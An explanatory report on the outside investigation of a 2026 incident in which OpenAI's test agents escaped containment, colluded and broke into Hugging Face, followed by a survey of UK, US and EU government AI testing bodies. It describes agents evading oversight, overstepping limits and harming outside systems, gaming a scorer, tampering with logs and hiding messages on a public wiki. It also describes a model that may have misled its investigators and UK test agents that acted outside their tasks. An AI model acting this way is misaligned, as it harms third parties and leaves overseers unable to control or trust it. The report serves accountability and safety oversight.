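In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It announced this the next day and then let outsiders examine what the agents had done.

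The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR had assessed how much harm Anthropic's models might do. This time it examined harm that had already happened, which makes the inquiry closer to an accident investigation.

### What OpenAI allowed

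*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' own report, describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two days in early August and another two in mid-August. The seven agreed questions included what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined an attack that they recognized was outside their task, and how they tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

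OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The scope excluded similar behaviour during training in May and June, as well as a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, it also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned remedies were.

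METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits were not a disguised payment, because the investigators spent them on the investigation, but they gave OpenAI control over how much analysis the investigators could do.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms. They stated on the first page that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. Companies under investigation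 often check a draft for factual errors, but emphasis and tone affect how serious an incident seems, and a company has an obvious interest in that.

### Records that OpenAI assembled

The evidence consisted mainly of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI compiled both sets. After their first visit, the investigators asked how it had done so, and the company invited them back for an explanation. In their second draft, the investigators noted that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set on the third visit.

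According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided the extra data. The investigators had also thought that a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had organized much of the cheating. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the report would probably have repeated this mistake.

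OpenAI deserves credit for releasing more data when the investigators asked, but the investigators could ask only about gaps they noticed. For example, a message mentioning an unfamiliar agent could alert them to a missing transcript, but nothing would alert them to a separate channel that nobody mentioned. The investigators acknowledged that their data did not include a small part of the activity related to the attack.

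Another group of OpenAI's agents had used a separate channel of this kind. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), they exchanged tips on cheating for about two months through a little-used German programming wiki, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters reported it. Senator Richard Blumenthal then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask whether the company had given the investigators any data about the wiki (Blumenthal, 2026).

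In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also successfully faked part of the record of what they did. The investigators saw only small tests that were easy to spot, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to find, so the true share may be higher. People had altered the data before the checkers saw it at the Bradken foundry and the Hamaoka nuclear plant, whereas here the agents under investigation had altered some of the data, with no apparent involvement by OpenAI. A second log that the agents could not reach would have given the investigators something to compare the transcripts with.

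### The next invitation

Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried that if their report embarrassed OpenAI too much, other developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this concern, along with METR's need for good relations with developers, had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

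David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that the investigators had only the access OpenAI chose to give them and would want to stay on good terms with the company. He thought the investigation needed dozens of people from organizations that were not trying to build a relationship with OpenAI.

Even an investigator with no interest in METR's future could have a good reason to soften a sentence, because the public learns less about the next incident if developers stop inviting investigators. Readers know from the disclosure that some sentences may have been softened, but they can't tell which ones. A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would ease this pressure, much as random assignment did for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

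### A suspect as research assistant

To read every transcript in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", as quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

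Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators could not question it or rerun it under different conditions.

MINT Research notes that Sol, as an analyst, repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and was too confident. A footnote in the report gives an example. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the AI agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, partly because other agents in the group had approved the submission. Readers discussed the footnote under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation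 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The investigators found no sign that either analyst had done this deliberately. But they could not rule out that Sol had intentionally misled them, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They thought reading so many transcripts of agents conspiring might have put the idea of colluding into Sol's analysis, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe Sol had deceived them but could not confirm this.

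Readers asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. OpenAI let the public see little of its models' unedited reasoning, so it may have been unwilling to send it to a competitor. Running a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. Measurements of correlated errors suggest that such a model would still have made many of the same mistakes as Sol, but it would have had less reason to protect Sol.

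People can also check a sample by hand. If the investigators read 60 randomly chosen transcripts in full and found that Sol had summarized all of them fairly, they could be 95% confident that it had misrepresented fewer than about 5% of all the transcripts. This would be a good test of Sol's general reliability but a poor way to find rare evidence. If only 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contained something crucial, a sample of 60 would have less than an even chance of including any of them.

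### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August the investigators published their 91-page report and OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside inquiry. The investigators did not see it in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI summarized its findings in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

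| | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | 12 May to 19 July, then the response |
| The agents' behaviour and reasoning | In detail | More briefly |
| Warnings that staff missed | Out of scope | Covered |
| Why safeguards failed | Out of scope | Covered |
| The break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Out of scope | Covered briefly |
| Planned changes | Out of scope | Covered |

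The outside report explained much better what the agents were trying to do. The investigators found that the agents could already work out the answers to their test, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said that the agents were stealing the answers. The difference matters for prevention, because a developer that hides its answers better would do little to stop agents like these. The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Only a handful had briefly considered alerting a person, and none did.

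Readers could check some of this themselves in the quoted reasoning. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including almost none, although the blog post quotes some.

OpenAI's account was more informative about the latent conditions. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and getting forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many other settings but not in these tests. The test itself made trouble more likely, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

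OpenAI published these damaging admissions voluntarily, but readers have to take its word for how its safeguards failed and whether the remedies will work. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It had also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour. If it tested the improved version on the same incident, the result is little evidence of how well the system would catch a different kind of attack. Outside investigators could have tested it on other incidents if the safeguards had been in scope.

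### Too narrow to be independent?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made an independent investigation impossible. In Nolan's account, Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane-crash inquiry in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The comparison is fair about the time but less fair about the evidence. OpenAI locked the main model away instead of deleting it, and gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It had cleared an earlier set of the agents' messages in July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but this was a side effect of repairs.

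In their report, the investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They valued bringing in outsiders while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and found the company forthcoming with answers and data. They are probably right that the public would have known much less without them. Wildeford's complaint still stands, because OpenAI's cooperation didn't widen the investigation's narrow scope.

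The wiki made the limits look worse. OpenAI responded that it considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. It promised to publish its own reporting framework. But similar incidents are useful to an investigator because they recur. Eastern Air Lines missed the cause of its oil-plug incidents while it treated each one separately.

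### Compared with a crash investigator

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR then joined an inquiry that could explain why the agents acted as they did, but not why OpenAI had left them unmonitored.

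The NTSB would not have had to stop there, because it can compel evidence and decide what to examine. If the FAA had been able to limit the inquiry into the 2025 collision near Washington to the week of the crash, the NTSB would have learned a lot about the helicopter's crew and the controller but much less about the badly placed route. An investigator with legal powers still depends on the organizations it investigates, but it doesn't need an invitation, and a manufacturer cannot delete part of the investigator's analysis.

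No American law required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done. Representative Pat Ryan said the company had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of similar cases. European law does require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. In the United States, Senator Blumenthal sent a letter asking questions that the inquiry had left out, including when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee first heard of the breaches, but a letter from one senator cannot compel an answer.

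Even an investigator with the NTSB's powers would need readable records. The METR and Redwood team could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning in more or less ordinary language. In OpenAI's own tests, the reasoning of Astra, the model it released in September, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Blumenthal cited warnings from safety researchers, including some who had worked on the inquiry, that technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder. Airliners must carry flight recorders so that investigators will have evidence after a crash. An equivalent rule for AI would have to apply while a developer is still designing the model.

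## Government testing of AI models

METR had to worry about whether developers would invite it back. A government tester is publicly funded and can have a legal right to examine models, so it has less reason to fear a company's reaction. But in late 2026 the main government testers in Britain and the United States still needed a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model. The European Union's AI Office could demand access, but there was no public sign that it had used this power. Governments can also weaken their own testers. In 2025 the US defence secretary cut most of the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which had been legally independent for four decades.

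### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organization inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of the government's supercomputers. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

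In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Anthropic had already restricted the model because of its hacking ability, but a company's warning about its own product can also serve as advertising. The institute's test gave other governments a reason to take the warning seriously without relying on Anthropic's word.

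No law entitles the institute to see a model. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute out of DSIT into a body at arm's length from ministers, Tech Monitor reported. Two years later, neither change had been made. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

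A legal right to test models matters even if companies cooperate voluntarily, especially when a developer has a worrying model and would rather not show it to anyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, also objects that no British regulator is responsible for acting on the test results. It wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

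DSIT, the department that runs the institute, also promotes the AI industry, as Japan's nuclear ministry promoted reactors. It has designated "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment and set up a unit with up to £500 million to back British AI. Its annual report lists two parts of the department as functionally independent, and the institute is not one of them.

The institute's access to models is also part of wider deals. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute priority access to the company's most advanced models. It also covers a possible version of Google's Gemini for government departments, another based on England's school curriculum, and early access to Google's scientific tools for British researchers. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and it lasts three years. It states that taking part will not help or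 harm Google when it competes for contracts. That protects rival suppliers, but a minister who hopes to put Gemini in schools still has a reason to dislike a damaging report about it.

The institute also shares people and methods with the developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with this experience are well placed to notice a weak test. The leaders do not all share this background, as the interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

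The joint research may be a bigger problem. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced shared data, joint publications and joint work on monitoring models' written reasoning. If the two organizations develop a monitoring method together, the institute will be badly placed to find its flaws when Google DeepMind relies on it in a safety case. The institute could reduce this problem by assigning the review to staff who did not work on the research.

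British access to AI models also depends on the US government. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes the episode and recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A British law requiring developers to share their models could not override an American export ban.

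### Unsanctioned actions during British tests

The institute's own tests have caused an incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 tests of hacking ability, and in ten of them AI agents took unauthorized actions. eWEEK reports 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some affected real people and systems unconnected to the tests. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

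The institute made this possible by giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that the developers use to block hacking. It had good reason to do both, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. A test with the filters on would partly measure the filters, which an attacker might find a way around. But these choices also left little to stop a misbehaving agent from affecting outside systems. The institute allowed internet access deliberately, whereas in Anthropic's own incidents an outside partner's tests had it by mistake. The institute also began these runs four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

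The set-up let the agents reach outsiders, but it does not explain why they did things that were not part of their task. The institute recorded no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. The results are therefore some evidence about the models, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, because customers' requests go through the filters.

Sagan warned that an added safeguard can cause the accident it is meant to prevent, and a safety test that attacks a stranger's software comes close to this. The institute could have run the agents in a copy of the internet or had a person approve anything they sent outside. Either precaution would have made the tests slower and less realistic, but that seems acceptable for most measurements of hacking ability, since the targets can be copies too.

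Testers also need time and computing power to run enough tests. At a rate of ten in 122, a tester who ran only eight would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. A government institute with its own supercomputers can run hundreds, as long as the developer provides the model early enough.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit in the Department of Commerce that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was in a poor state by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's. It had hired a director in April, whom the government fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months.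 Since then, the head of its parent institute had also served as its acting director, and other staff had left.

CAISSI had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. An unpublished evaluation can still be useful if the developer fixes the problems CAISSI finds. But nobody else can check the evaluation, and customers cannot tell a model that passed from one that CAISSI never tested.

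| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
| How it gets models before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary cooperation by developers |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff and an interim director | No permanent director, and recent departures |
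| Publication | Publishes research, reports and testing tools | Has stopped publishing evaluations |
| Who supervises it | The technology secretary's department | The Department of Commerce and, increasingly, the White House |

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed this to the news site The Information. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Department of Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November two former officials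 told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they agree that the White House was gaining control of CAISSI.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Supporters of the move expect it to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a tester achieves little if nobody important listens to it. The Columbia board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the shuttle's technical authority directly, and RAF officers took safety more seriously when an air marshal did.

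Those arrangements moved safety staff away from managers who had schedules to meet, whereas CAISSI is moving closer to officials whose administration has made winning the AI race a central aim. In October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. A finding that the best American model was too dangerous to release would make that job harder.

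By November the hoped-for money had not arrived either, although budgets take longer than a few months to change. The White House could answer much of the criticism by having CAISI resume publishing its evaluations, with only the dangerous details removed. This would make it harder for officials to change a result unnoticed.

### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

CAISSI is part of a wider system for testing models before release. President Trump set out much of it in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which deals with hacking ability. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works:

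1. A small group of national security officials develops a classified test of how good models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks developers who take part to give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of other customers.

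Liu's main objection is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. SUBSAFE avoids this problem by having a separate office audit the work. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, even though early access to a powerful model is valuable.

Keeping the tests secret has some advantages. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a public test, and attackers might learn from the details which abilities to look for. Liu's remedy would keep the tests secret. The Department of Defense would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose staff already have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still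 make the final decision. Involving the centres would take extra time, which could be a problem if their work had to fit within the 30 days.

These centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Department of Defense. In 2025 the defence secretary gave officials seven days to end all contractor support for the Pentagon's test office, including support from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

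The framework has other gaps that better assessors would not fill. Its threshold is based on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Developers can also decline to take part. In September the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were complying.

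### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the model may pose a "systemic risk", especially after a warning from the office's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual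 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company.

So far the office has publicly used only the first power. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information on, among other things, how they use outside evaluators and monitor the use of their models. The office sent these requests after the two companies' models had hacked outside organizations and it had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient,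 according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents.

It is sensible for the office to start with questions, and inadequate answers would give it a legal ground for testing the models itself. But false paperwork can look fine, as it did at Bradken and Hamaoka, so the office will learn more if it sometimes tests a model whose documents seem satisfactory. The law allows this only where there may be a systemic risk, so the office can't pick models at random.

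Before August the EU had depended on developers' consent, like everyone else. It spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The British institute, which had no legal power, had tested the model in April. Developers can evidently choose which governments see a model first, and a tester with a reputation for technical skill and good relations may get access sooner than one relying on a law that has yet to take effect.

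The office's main weakness is a shortage of staff. Christoph writes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test them. In a report, the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. If the Commission appoints outside experts, many of the best candidates will have worked with the developers or at METR and similar groups. An evaluation ordered by law could therefore rely on the same people and methods as a voluntary one. The office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on evaluators who work inside companies.

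National pride is less of a problem in the EU, because the leading developers are nearly all American. Europe has little reason to protect them and might be tempted to treat them harshly. The pressure to protect them comes from the US government. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. An official deciding whether to order a test of an American model would have to consider Washington's response as well as the model's risk.

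### The Pentagon's test office

Congress dealt with a similar conflict of interest in weapons buying more than forty years ago. Rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an expensive anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, and in 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director oversees tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions by the kind of people who would use them. The U.S. Code makes the office independent of the officials who buy weapons, and gives it several protections that CAISSI lacks:

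- The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent, on fitness for the job and without regard to political affiliation.
- The president can remove the director at any time, but must tell Congress why.
- The director can speak directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval.

Other parts of the law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, give the director access to all relevant records and the right to send observers to tests. The director sends an annual report to Congress and the secretary at the same time, so the secretary cannot hold it back. However, the director only advises, so the Pentagon can still buy a weapon that did badly in tests.

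The law did much less to protect the office's staff. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end all contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The law already required the director to have "sufficient" staff but did not define the word.

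The office had 89 authorized civilian posts just before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. It had about three programmes for every civilian post before the cuts, almost six in June and almost four in January. If it had kept the 92 programmes it dropped, it would have had almost six per post in January.

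The cuts reduced the office's knowledge as well as its staff. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but staff said they now had more programmes, or programmes in areas they knew little about. The Institute for Defense Analyses held the office's test data, and when its contract stopped, staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office was independent of the people who buy weapons, but it relied on a contractor that the secretary could dismiss to do its work.

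The effect on AI is harder to measure. The best-informed public account is *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* by Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the office's last two directors before the cuts, who have a reason to defend it. They argue that AI needs more testing than older weapons do because it can behave unpredictably, change as its data change, and give wrong answers with confidence. Soldiers who have not seen it tested may trust it too much, or refuse to use it even when it works. They also want automated tools to help with the testing, but warn that the Pentagon has dismissed experienced people before such tools are reliable. AI models share many errors, so an AI tester could well miss the fault that makes an AI weapon fail.

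New technology may also escape the office's oversight because of how the Pentagon buys it. One purchasing route, meant for rapid prototyping and quick delivery, had about 110 projects in February 2026, and the office oversaw 15 of them. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services might use this route to avoid realistic testing. A service that wants a swarm of AI-guided drones quickly would have a reason to choose it.

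Congress has tried to repair some of the damage with a law, passed in late 2025, that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and to fund its support from research centres. But in August 2026, senators and members of the House complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had still not justified the cuts and had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law requires an unclassified report to Congress but does not mention a website, so the Pentagon may not have broken it. Anyone outside government who wants to know how a weapon performed now depends on a member of Congress to share the report.
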